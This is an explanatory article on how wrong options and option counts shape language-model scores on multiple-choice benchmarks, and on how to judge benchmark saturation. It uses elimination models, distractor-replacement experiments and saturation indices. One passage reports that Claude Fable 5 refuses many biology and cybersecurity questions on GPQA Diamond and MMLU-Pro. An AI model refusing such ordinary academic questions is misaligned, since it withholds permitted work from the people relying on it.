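# Easy and hard wrong options in multiple-choice tests of language models: saturation and the competence gap

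## How the wrong options set the difficulty of a question

A multiple-choice question asks for the best answer from a list. The format dates from 1914, when Frederick Kelly devised the Kansas Silent Reading Test to measure pupils' reading comprehension efficiently. It spread because clerks, and later machines, could mark it quickly. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted it for much the same reason. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace this history in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs* and report that 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for its model GPT-4 were multiple-choice. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with an agreed way of scoring them, and developers compare models by the share of questions each one gets right.

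The share of questions a model answers correctly depends on the wrong answers as well as on the questions. A model can score close to 100% when the wrong answers are easy to rule out, then miss many of the same questions when the wrong answers are more plausible. Judging whether models have solved a benchmark therefore requires knowing how the wrong answers affect the score.

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with two different sets of options:

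| Option | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cairo | Sydney |
| B | Canberra | Canberra |
| C | Paris | Melbourne |
| D | Tokyo | Brisbane |

Test writers call the question text the *stem*. The option that counts as correct, here Canberra, is the *key*, and each wrong option is a *distractor*. A stem, its key and its distractors form an *item*, so the table contains two items that share a stem and a key. In the *easy setting*, the distractors are easy to tell from the key. The *hard setting* uses the same stems and keys with distractors that are hard to tell from the key.

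The *chance score* is the average score from blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of options. It is 25% in both columns, but the columns differ a great deal in difficulty. A person who has never heard of Canberra, but knows that Cairo, Paris and Tokyo are in other countries, will get the first item right. The same person may well choose Sydney in the second.

### Knowing, ruling out and reading cues

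A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can answer without seeing any options. A question that asks for a short written answer would test that knowledge directly, and Balepur and colleagues recommend such questions as a partial replacement for multiple choice.

Ruling out the distractors takes different knowledge. The person in the example uses facts about Egypt, France and Japan to answer a question about Australia. Elimination is a sensible way to reason and uses real knowledge, but not the knowledge requested in the stem. Language models could not always work this way, because earlier evaluations usually scored each option separately and took the best-scoring one. Evaluators later settled on a prompt that contains the question and all the options, as in a human exam, which lets the model compare them.

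The wording of the options can also reveal the key. In their standard review of item-writing guidelines for educational testing, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) list clues that writers should avoid. Words such as "always" and "never" often mark an option as false. An option may repeat a word from the stem, or it may be the only one that fits the stem's grammar, as when the stem ends in "an" and only one option begins with a vowel. A key that stands out, for instance because it is much longer than the other options, is easier to guess. The list also includes blatantly absurd options, so the easy column above is a badly written item by the standards of classroom testing. Some cues are strong enough that a test-taker can guess the key without seeing the stem.

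A score doesn't show whether a correct answer came from knowledge, elimination or guessing. Changing the wrong options usually makes little difference to someone who firmly knows the answer, but it changes how often elimination and guessing succeed. It can also affect someone with partial knowledge. A person who half remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia may choose it when the other option is Cairo but switch to Sydney if that is offered instead.

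### A model of elimination

In 1954 Leo Nedelsky proposed a way to set pass marks that assumed a borderline candidate rules out the answers that look wrong and guesses among the rest. *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes a statistical model that extends this assumption to candidates of every ability. In the model, candidates never reject the correct answer, and they judge each wrong option separately. Among candidates of the same ability, recognising one option as wrong does not change the chance of recognising another.

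The simplest version gives every distractor the same probability *e* of elimination. Suppose an item has *N* options, so *N* − 1 distractors. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − e^N) / (N(1 − e))

Guessing evenly among the options that survive elimination is equivalent to shuffling all the options and picking the first survivor. The key is equally likely to land in any of the *N* positions. If it lands first, the answerer always picks it. If it lands second, the answerer picks it only after eliminating the one distractor ahead of it, which happens with probability *e*. In third place the probability is *e* squared, and so on down to e^(N−1) in last place. The accuracy is the average of these *N* probabilities, and summing the series gives the fraction above. Accuracy equals the chance score when *e* is 0 and approaches 100% as *e* approaches 1.

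Some worked values:

| Probability of eliminating each distractor | 4 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 63% |

In the first column of scores, an answerer who can dismiss each distractor 95% of the time gets 93% of four-option items right. When the stems and correct answers stay the same but the distractors are ones that the same answerer can dismiss only half the time, the score falls to 47%.

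In the row for 0.95, the score falls to 20% at 100 options even though the distractors are as easy as before. Each of the 99 distractors has only a one-in-twenty chance of surviving elimination, but about five typically remain, and the answerer has to guess among those and the key. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 options per question and two pools of distractors, one easier and one harder.

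Distractor difficulty and option count therefore affect accuracy separately, and a score alone does not show which one has changed. Ten options at *e* = 0.5 and 100 options at *e* = 0.95 both give an accuracy of 20%. A benchmark builder who changes both at once and reports only the drop in accuracy cannot tell how much of it came from better distractors.

In the full model *e* depends on the answerer and the distractor together. Bechger and colleagues write the answerer's ability as θ and the difficulty of recognising a given distractor as wrong as ζ, and set

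e = exp(θ − ζ) / (1 + exp(θ − ζ))

When ability equals difficulty, *e* is 0.5. It reaches 0.95 when ability exceeds difficulty by about 2.9. Whether a distractor is easy or hard therefore depends on the test taker, and a distractor that is hard for one language model may be easy for its successor.

### Where real answerers depart from the formula

A single value of *e* for a whole benchmark hides large differences between items. Suppose one language model eliminates each distractor with probability 0.95 on every item. Another knows the answer to half the items and eliminates each distractor with probability 0.9 on the other half. With four options, both score 93%. With 100 options, the first scores only 20%, while the second gets the half it knows and a tenth of the rest, for a total of 55%. A forecast for the 100-option test from the four-option score would therefore be badly wrong for at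 least one of them.

Mistakes are also often correlated. Someone who cannot rule out Sydney probably cannot rule out Melbourne either, since the missing fact is the same. In the extreme case, an answerer eliminates all the distractors of an item with probability 0.95 and otherwise eliminates none. Accuracy is then 96% with four options and still 95% with 100, compared with the 20% in the table, which assumes independence. Adding distractors lowers the score to the extent that they can mislead an answerer who would have eliminated the others, so a hundred distractors based on the same mistake lower it little more than one does.

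An item's difficulty also depends on how survival is distributed among its distractors, and one strong distractor can lower accuracy more than three moderate ones. If three distractors each survive a third of the time, one survives on average, and the formula gives an accuracy of 60%. If one distractor always survives and the other two never do, the average is still one, but accuracy is 50%.

The basic model also assumes that the answerer never rejects the key. Bechger and colleagues show that this makes the key more likely to be chosen than any distractor at every level of ability. Misconceptions violate this assumption. Many people, for example, are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so they would reject Canberra. An answerer with a strong misconception can score below chance, which the model does not allow.

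One remedy is to let the guess favour some surviving options over others. R Documentation's *nedelsky-methods*, a manual page for statistical software, describes a version in which each option has an attractiveness weight, fixed at 1 for the key, and the answerer picks a surviving option with probability proportional to its weight. If nobody eliminates anything in the hard column, and Sydney has a weight of 3 and every other option a weight of 1, the key is picked one time in six, or 17% of the time, compared with a chance score of 25%. But Bechger and colleagues show that, for an item with two options, different combinations of ability, distractor difficulty and attractiveness yield exactly the same probability of a correct answer. We then cannot tell from right-or-wrong scores whether people failed to see that a distractor was wrong or found it appealing when they guessed.

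*A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams* (2021) offers a rival account that doesn't involve elimination. In this model, the examinee either knows the item or does not, has some impression of how plausible each option is, and chooses the most plausible. The correct answer is the signal and the distractors are noise. A distractor can seem more plausible than the correct answer, and each added distractor is another chance for this to happen.

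This is probably closer to what a language model does when an evaluator takes its single most probable answer letter. A model tested this way does not eliminate options and then choose at random among the rest. When it is unsure, it may still favor certain positions in the list, such as option A, whatever they contain. The elimination formula has no term for this *position habit* or for cues in the wording. It shows how two controls combine under stated assumptions, and its *e* summarizes a score rather than describing a mental process.

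### What makes a distractor work

In educational testing, a wrong option, or distractor, works only if some test-takers choose it. The usual rule of thumb is that each distractor should attract at least about 5% of them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) traces this rule to Haladyna and Downing's 1993 article on how many options a question needs and to a 2017 review of distractor research by Gierl and colleagues. The rule doesn't apply to very easy questions, which more than 90% of people answer correctly.

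The exemption exists because, if 91% choose the key, only 9% remain and at most one distractor can reach the 5% threshold. In the elimination model, three equally difficult distractors are each chosen by 5% of people when accuracy is 85%, which corresponds to an *e* of about 0.89. A distractor that people rule out about nine times in ten is therefore barely useful by this standard. The rule also doesn't carry over to very long lists, because 99 distractors at 5% each would need 495% of the answers.

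A distractor should draw people who lack the knowledge being tested. If the strongest candidates prefer it to the key, the question is probably a *defective item*, meaning it has a wrong key, no right answer or more than one defensible answer.

Resemblance to the key is the best-supported explanation for why a distractor attracts test-takers. *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options* (Ludewig, Schwerter and McElvany, 2023) analysed which options 924 German fourth graders chose in a vocabulary test that asked for synonyms. A few features of the options explained much of the pattern, and the distracting ones were related meaning and similar spelling. A child who picks a word of related meaning has shown a gap in vocabulary, but one who picks a word because it looks like the right one may only have read too fast. Similar spelling can therefore make an item harder without making it a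 better test of vocabulary.

Research on predicting difficulty also suggests that wrong options matter. *Structure-Aware Modeling of Multiple-Choice Questions Improves Automatic Difficulty Estimation* (2026) tests programs that estimate an item's difficulty from its text. In both subject domains tested, adding a separate representation of the distractors improved predictions beyond what the stem and key supplied, and this was the most important factor in the comparison. The result shows that distractor text contains information about difficulty. The study did not measure plausibility directly, so it does not show that plausible distractors make items harder.

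*Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (Seyler, Yahya and Berberich, 2016) describes a program that writes quiz questions from a database of facts and measures how easily each distractor could be confused with the key. One of its clues is "This president from Illinois won a Grammy," and the key is Barack Obama. Harry Truman is an easy distractor, and Ronald Reagan is a hard one because he had a Hollywood career. For each person, the program estimates the probability that the clue would be easy if that person were the answer. A distractor's *confusability* is 1 minus the difference between its probability and the key's, so it is highest when the two are equal. A set of distractors is as confusable as its most confusable member, which fits the earlier point about one excellent distractor. Crowd workers judged which of two distractors was more confusing in each of 400 items, and the majority's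 choice matched the program's in 76% of them. Chance agreement would be about 50%, and the researchers had picked the items with the largest differences in estimated confusability, so the measure is useful but rough.

Easy distractors seem able to make a hard question easy. Someone who does not know which president won a Grammy can still easily pick Obama over Julius Caesar and Napoleon. This seems to contradict Seyler and colleagues' further general claim that a hard question stays hard whatever the distractors, because the answerer still has to know the answer. The claim is more reasonable for the distractors their program produces, which are all of the same broad type as the key and nearly satisfy the clue. Their study did not test the claim, because its crowd workers compared distractors with each other.

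An experiment on language models provides much more direct evidence against the general claim. Song and Park took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and replaced every distractor with the name of an unrelated city, leaving the stems and keys unchanged. The benchmarks were MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects; ARC, which contains school science questions; CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; and HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of a short text. The researchers cut CommonsenseQA's five options to four to match the other benchmarks. They tested three small open models (Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3) with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table gives the models' accuracies and the value of *e* that would produce each accuracy in the elimination formula.

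| Benchmark | Original distractors | Equivalent *e* | City names | Equivalent *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.2% | 0.67 | 98.6% | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 0.80 | 98.5% | 0.99 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 0.88 | 99.1% | 0.99 |
| ARC | 91.4% | 0.94 | 99.7% | above 0.99 |

Replacing the wrong options with city names cut these models' error rate on MMLU from two questions in five to about one in seventy, with no further training. It also made scores on the four benchmarks almost identical, though the original scores had spanned 31 points. Differences in difficulty that had looked like differences between subjects largely disappeared when the original wrong options were removed.

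Elimination may not fully explain the jump, because the correct answer stands out when three options are cities and the fourth is a chemical reaction. Item writers try to avoid this flaw. A model could get many of these items right by spotting the mismatch, without understanding the chemistry. Song and Park also found a jump of this size only in small models and tested no frontier systems. A model that already scores in the nineties with the original distractors has little room to improve.

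The few remaining failures show that even absurd distractors need checking. Song and Park reviewed 30 of them by hand and found that, in most, swapping the distractors had created a second right answer. Fifteen involved stems with "not" or "except", where a city name is often correct. For example, "Lisbon" is a correct answer to a question asking which option is not a mammal. In six more, the city was a plausible answer, usually because the question was about a place. The other nine pointed to possible faults in the benchmark, including three wrong answer keys.

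The 5% rule is hard to apply to language models because there is seldom a large population of test-takers whose choices can be counted. Song and Park instead use the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters. They set aside the model's preferred option and measure how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options, on a scale from 0, where one option has all of it, to 1, where all have equal amounts. Benchmark averages ranged from 0.49 for CommonsenseQA to 0.57 for ARC. For single items, the measure was close to useless as a general label because the correlation between one model's values and another's was near zero. A distractor that appears strong from one model's probabilities therefore needs to be tested again on another model.

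## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated, and why

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level the benchmark allows and so close together that random error could account for the differences. If the scores are that close together but not near the highest level, the benchmark has *stagnated*. The leading models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or flawed to tell them apart, and later models' scores may spread out again. The definition leaves out human performance because several models can outscore people and still differ clearly from one another. Developers often use the term differently, calling a benchmark saturated once a single model scores close to 100%.

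Everyday use of "saturated" can differ greatly from this definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. The software company Vellum lists 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. These scores still separate the models very well, so the benchmark was not saturated in the stricter sense, although it had no room left to measure improvements on Astra.

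### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the five best models, from s₁ down to s₅, and the number of questions, *n*. Each score contains some random error, since a different sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. The usual size of that error is the *standard error*, which they estimate as

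SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

The standard error of the difference between the first and the fifth model combines the two:

SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

Dividing the actual difference by this error gives a ratio *R*, and the index *S* follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap between first and fifth place is tiny compared with its standard error. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. A benchmark reaches 0.7 when the gap is about 0.6 standard errors.

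On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model in their data scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. With that many problems, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 percentage points. The one-point gap is therefore 0.30 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92.

The index depends heavily on the first formula dividing by the square root of *n*, where the textbook version divides by *n* itself. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. The table gives their figures for five benchmarks, and its last column shows the index calculated from the same scores with the textbook version.

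| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with textbook error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all. Akhtar and colleagues made the same comparison across all their benchmarks. The two versions ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but placed only 18% of them in the same band out of five. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. Both versions also treat the models' scores as independent, although all the models answer the same questions. Comparing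 two models question by question can usually detect smaller differences than comparing their total scores.

The second condition, closeness to the ceiling, must be checked separately. Nobody knows the true maximum of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, which means the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models score only about 79%. The researchers classify this as stagnation, which the index alone doesn't show.

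### Which benchmarks saturate

The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks. The researchers reviewed 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had usable leaderboards. They added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, and the study analyzed 14 of these in relation to saturation.

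Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 in the very high band. The bands depend heavily on the error formula, so this share of nearly half is the result under one reasonable setting and could change under another.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included the properties together, however, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Highly cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but this association was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age.

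Size was the other consistent predictor, and larger benchmarks were less saturated. Part of this effect follows from the formula, because the standard error shrinks as *n* grows. If five models keep the same scores while a benchmark grows from 100 questions to 10,000, an index of 0.90 drops to 0.35. The added questions make small differences easier to detect without making the test harder.

Private test sets, whose questions developers cannot see, were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone gives no lasting protection against saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, still sees value in secrecy. Since October 2026, tests with private questions or answers have made up 60% of its combined index.

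Expert authorship may slow saturation. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after years of use. The comparison is imperfect because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the fully synthetic ones were very new.

The study also compared 28 closed-ended benchmarks, a group that includes multiple-choice tests, with 31 that ask for a free answer. The two groups were of similar age, and the study found no meaningful difference in saturation between them. Switching to written answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will take longer to saturate. The researchers recorded the answer format but not the quality of the distractors, so the study doesn't show whether a multiple-choice test with stronger distractors would take longer to saturate.

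### Scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro in late 2026

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that people outside the field would fail even with web access. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, from about the end of 2025, the five best models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%.

The scores have since risen and bunched together. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a page that collects developers' own figures, lists six models from December 2025 to April 2026 with scores between 93.2% and 94.4%, a range of about two questions. The top five scores give a saturation index of 0.99, or 0.89 with the textbook error, so both formulas lead to the same verdict here.

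Results from later in the year are much the same. jc-aiwiki lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 94.1%, citing Anthropic's system card, and marks the benchmark as saturated. LLM Reference lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 94.2%, from the launch table that its developer, Moonshot, published in October. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, at 96.0%, a figure Vellum takes from OpenAI's announcement. Its lead over the best spring score is 1.6 points, or about three questions, which is smaller than the standard errors of about 2 to 3 points that the research organisation Epoch AI found when it ran GPQA Diamond on earlier models.

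*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations", along with MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

A headline score can also combine the work of two models. Claude Fable 5 refuses many questions about biology and cybersecurity. In the tests reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, the evaluator passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This mainly affected GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the pair scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, or 55.56% if refusals count as failures. The older model therefore correctly answered more than a third of all the questions.

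### Four explanations for a high, flat score

Five models could all score between 93% and 95% because they have mastered the skill, because the distractors are weak, because the questions leaked into the training data, or because errors in the answer key keep every model below 100%. To find out which of these explanations apply, an evaluator has to change the test or inspect the remaining mistakes.

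| Explanation | Harder distractors, same stems and keys | New questions of the same kind | Questions the best models still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is mastered | Score stays high | Score stays high | Few, and many of them defective |
| The distractors are weak | Score falls | Score stays high if the new distractors are equally weak | Mostly those with the strongest distractors |
| The items leaked | Score may stay high | Score falls | Mostly those that did not leak |
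| Wrong keys cap the score | Score stays near the cap | Score rises if the new keys are sound | Models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong |

The first two columns of results have to be read together, because a high score with harder distractors could reflect either mastery or memorisation. A model that has memorised "Canberra" as the answer to a particular stem will choose it whatever the other options are. New questions can separate the two explanations if they are as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise, a lower score might only mean that the new questions are harder. A lower score with harder distractors can also mislead, because a new "wrong" option that is defensible will lower the score of a model that knows the subject.

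A more direct sign of a leak is that a model can fill in missing parts of real test questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude did this with an accuracy that was hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. A model can also do well on a public test without having seen its questions, if its developers have repeatedly tuned it to that style of question. Searching the training data for exact copies would not detect this.

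Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a formula for how leaks and easiness wear a benchmark out. They write the power of one item to distinguish between models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models, and *z* measures from 0 to 1 how far the item has leaked or become a target for tuning. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals capability and declines on either side. An item that the leading models all get right or all get wrong does little to show which is better. A fully leaked item has *z* = 1 and contributes nothing, even if it was once hard.

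In these terms, weak distractors keep θ low, and better ones may raise it enough for the same stem to separate models again. Better distractors don't change *z*, so replacing the distractors of a leaked item may leave its score as high and as uninformative as before.

Errors in the answer key limit the score of even a model that answers every question correctly. If ten of 198 keyed answers were wrong, such a model would score about 95%. A model could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the key, by luck, or by having seen the key, so a higher score would be a warning sign.

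When the best models have similar scores well below 100%, the answer key may contain errors, or some questions may be too hard for all of them. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* had scores of 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30% as of October 1, 2026. These scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so an expert would have to read the questions that all three models missed and check whether the models chose the same option. Agreement on a single "wrong" option suggests a bad key or a shared misconception, while scattered answers suggest that the models did not know.

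Several causes may affect a benchmark's scores at once. Akhtar and colleagues point to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that scores solutions with automatic tests. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, which lowered scores, and that scores increasingly reflected training on the software projects the tasks came from, which raised them. Artificial Analysis dealt with a similar mixture in October 2026, when it updated its factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, by removing saturated and public questions, revising ambiguous or wrong ones and adding new material.

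### What replacing the distractors can show

Song and Park's city-name experiment is relevant to the second explanation. Three small models rose above 98% on all four benchmarks, so nearly all the difficulty they had with the questions depended on the choice of distractors.

That does not mean the models knew the subjects, since the key may have stood out as the only option that wasn't a city. A good control would hide the stem and keep the city names. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the mismatch alone would be enough for the models to find the key. Song and Park do not report that combination, but they made two other changes to the original items.

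| Benchmark | Original items | Stem hidden | Key replaced by "No Answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 17.1% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 36.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 32.4% |
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 40.8% |

To hide the stem, the researchers replaced each piece of its text with a mask symbol and left the options unchanged. A model's score on this version is its *options-only accuracy*. On CommonsenseQA it was close to the 25% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag it was 58%, so the models could often find the right ending without reading the text before it. Either the endings contain cues or the models had seen them before, and this result doesn't show which.

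In the other condition, the researchers replaced the right answer with "No Answer", which then counted as correct. On MMLU, the models chose it less often than blind guessing would. For at least half of all ARC questions, the models answered the original version correctly but failed once the right answer was removed. A model that recognised each distractor as wrong would have chosen "No Answer". The simple elimination formula, which assumes that nobody rejects the key, would predict no change. The models behaved more as if they were picking the option that fitted best. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for a letter and did not mention that all the ordinary options might be wrong.

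As a control for sensitivity to irrelevant text, Song and Park also added "(Score: 10/10)" to the end of each question. Mean accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points on any benchmark, so altering the text does not by itself explain the large changes in the other conditions.

Their entropy measure, which rates how evenly a model spreads probability over the options other than its favourite, was an attempt to see competition between options without changing the items. They rescale the probabilities of those options so that they sum to 1, and compute

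H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂(N − 1)

where *N* is the number of options and the sum runs over those that remain. Suppose a model gives its favourite 70% and the others 24%, 3% and 3%. The rescaled values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and *H* is 0.58. A model that gives its favourite 99% and the others 0.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% also gets 0.58. In the first case one option is a serious rival to the favourite, and in the second none is. *H* takes no account of how small the leftovers are. ARC had the highest average of the four benchmarks even though it was the easiest with its original distractors.

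So a high *H* is not evidence that the distractors are strong. Song and Park pair it with the probability of the favourite, which distinguishes the two cases above. They use *H* only to describe whole benchmarks, and even there it can be unstable. When they restored the fifth option they had cut from CommonsenseQA, the average *H* rose from 0.39 to 0.60 for Llama-3 but stayed at 0.32 for Qwen-2.5.

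The experiment was more useful for finding bad items. It exposed nine that were possibly faulty. Three had wrong keys. The correct answer to one should have been a biotic factor, meaning a living influence on a population, but its key was the destruction of the ozone layer. Another three were HellaSwag texts that could plausibly continue in several ways. The last three each had a different fault. In one, spreadsheet software had apparently turned fractions into dates, so the probability of rolling a three on a die appeared as "6-Jan".

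However, the city-name test misses most flawed questions. Song and Park could match 373 of their MMLU questions with MMLU-Redux, in which experts re-examined MMLU and found nine of the 373 to be flawed. The city-name test flagged two questions, both among the nine, and missed the other seven. Adding an AI classifier that looked for unclear wording raised the number found to four but also produced seven false alarms. A question that passes the test may still have a wrong answer key, particularly if models can pick the keyed answer simply because it is not a city.

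All these accuracies come from compressed versions of the small models, which had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing first. Song and Park also ran models of up to 72 billion parameters, mainly to see whether the probability patterns held, but they did not test a frontier model. With city names as the wrong options, a model that already scores 95% could gain its last five points whether the original distractors were weak or strong, so an evaluator has to make the distractors harder to find out whether weak ones explain the model's score.

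## Making an existing set of options harder

An evaluator can make a test harder without writing new questions. The usual methods are to add options, to replace one option with "None of the above", to join two questions into one, and to choose wrong options that resemble the correct one. All of these tend to lower scores, but a longer list, an unfamiliar format or an accidental second right answer can also lower them. Useful experiments help to tell these causes apart.

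### From four options to ten: MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to make a benchmark harder by adding options, though its results are now dated. It was built when the leading models had stayed at 86% to 87% on MMLU for about a year, and it changed three things at once.

To filter out easy questions, the researchers first ran eight small models on all of MMLU and discarded every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which removed 5,886 of 13,937. They then added science and mathematics problems from a website and two existing collections, and these problems make up 43% of the finished benchmark. Finally, they used GPT-4-Turbo to write six more wrong options for each question. Experts checked the result with help from another model and found 2,266 supposedly wrong options that were right. After they deleted such options, 83% of the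 questions had ten options and the average was 9.47.

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, reasoning step by step on both. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 86.5% to 63.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from about 2 points to 9. But Wang and colleagues did not test models on the final questions with only four options, so their results do not show how much of the drop came from the longer lists of options.

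Their figures do allow a rough estimate. Suppose GPT-4o answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. A score of 88.7% with four options then means that it answers 84.9% of the questions without guessing, and with ten options it would score 86.4%. Fewer lucky guesses therefore account for about 2 of the 16 points lost.

Filtering could account for much more. If GPT-4o had answered all 5,886 discarded questions correctly, its score on the remaining 8,051 with the original four options would have been 80.4%. A lower chance of guessing correctly on those harder questions would reduce that to about 76.5%. Filtering and guessing could therefore explain up to 12 of the 16 points, without counting the effects of the new questions or the appeal of any new distractor. This is an upper limit because GPT-4o surely missed some of the discarded questions.

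*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. It describes an experiment that kept MMLU-Pro's questions and varied the number of options from one to nine. Most models lost only a little accuracy as the number of options grew, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo lost more. The extra options probably did less to make MMLU-Pro hard than its reputation suggests.

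### Longer lists on the same questions

Other experiments have changed the number of options while keeping the questions fixed, and the effect varies with the task. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) uses questions from Sri Lankan school exams, the hardest of which have five options. When the researchers deleted one wrong option at random, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.0 points and GPT-4o gained 5.5. A model that guessed every answer would gain only 5 points, from 20% to 25%, so the models had probably chosen some of the deleted options through real mistakes rather than guessing.

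*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compares questions with 5 and 11 options. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the extra options did not significantly affect the accuracy of GPT-4o or the Llama models. A model that works out the number can find it in a list of any length. On bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, every model's accuracy changed significantly, though not always in the same direction. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which uses much longer lists of up to 160 options, accuracy falls steadily across varied tasks.

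*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) reports the most informative test on a current model. Bayram took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more to each, copied from other questions in the same subject. A program found up to 100 candidate options for each question, mostly from questions with similar stems, and a language model had to pick five, even when the candidates were poor.

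GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of these questions in both forms, at a low reasoning setting. Its score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. It got 115 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and in 102 of those it chose a borrowed option. Fewer lucky guesses alone would have lowered its score by less than one percentage point.

Many of the losses came from negative stems, which contain a word such as "not". A borrowed option can easily be a second right answer to such a stem, as some city names were in Song and Park's experiment. Bayram identified these stems with a keyword rule and compared them with the rest. The last column below gives the score that the elimination formula predicts for ten options if the five new distractors are as easy to dismiss as the old ones.

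| Questions | Number | Five options | Ten options | Formula's forecast for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stems | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | 76.3% |
| Other stems | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| All | 981 | 93.7% | 83.1% | 86.5% |

On ordinary stems, the score falls by almost exactly what the formula predicts for five more distractors of the same strength. The close match may be partly luck, since the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that all distractors are alike. On negative stems, the score is 12 points below the forecast, as expected if some borrowed options were correct. Reviewers of a sample of the full benchmark found questions where both the key and a borrowed option were defensible. Weighted for how Bayram drew the sample, the share of such questions was 16% in one reviewer's records and 6% in the other's, with some cases unresolved.

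Another weakness of the comparison is that the position of the key changed along with the length of the list, because Bayram shuffled the ten options but left the original five in their old order. According to *ABCD* (2026), many models do best on MMLU-Pro when its options stay in their published order, and even small changes of position lower their scores a lot. Bayram describes a better design, not yet run, that would keep the original options at A to E, append the new ones at F to J, and compare that version with shuffled ones.

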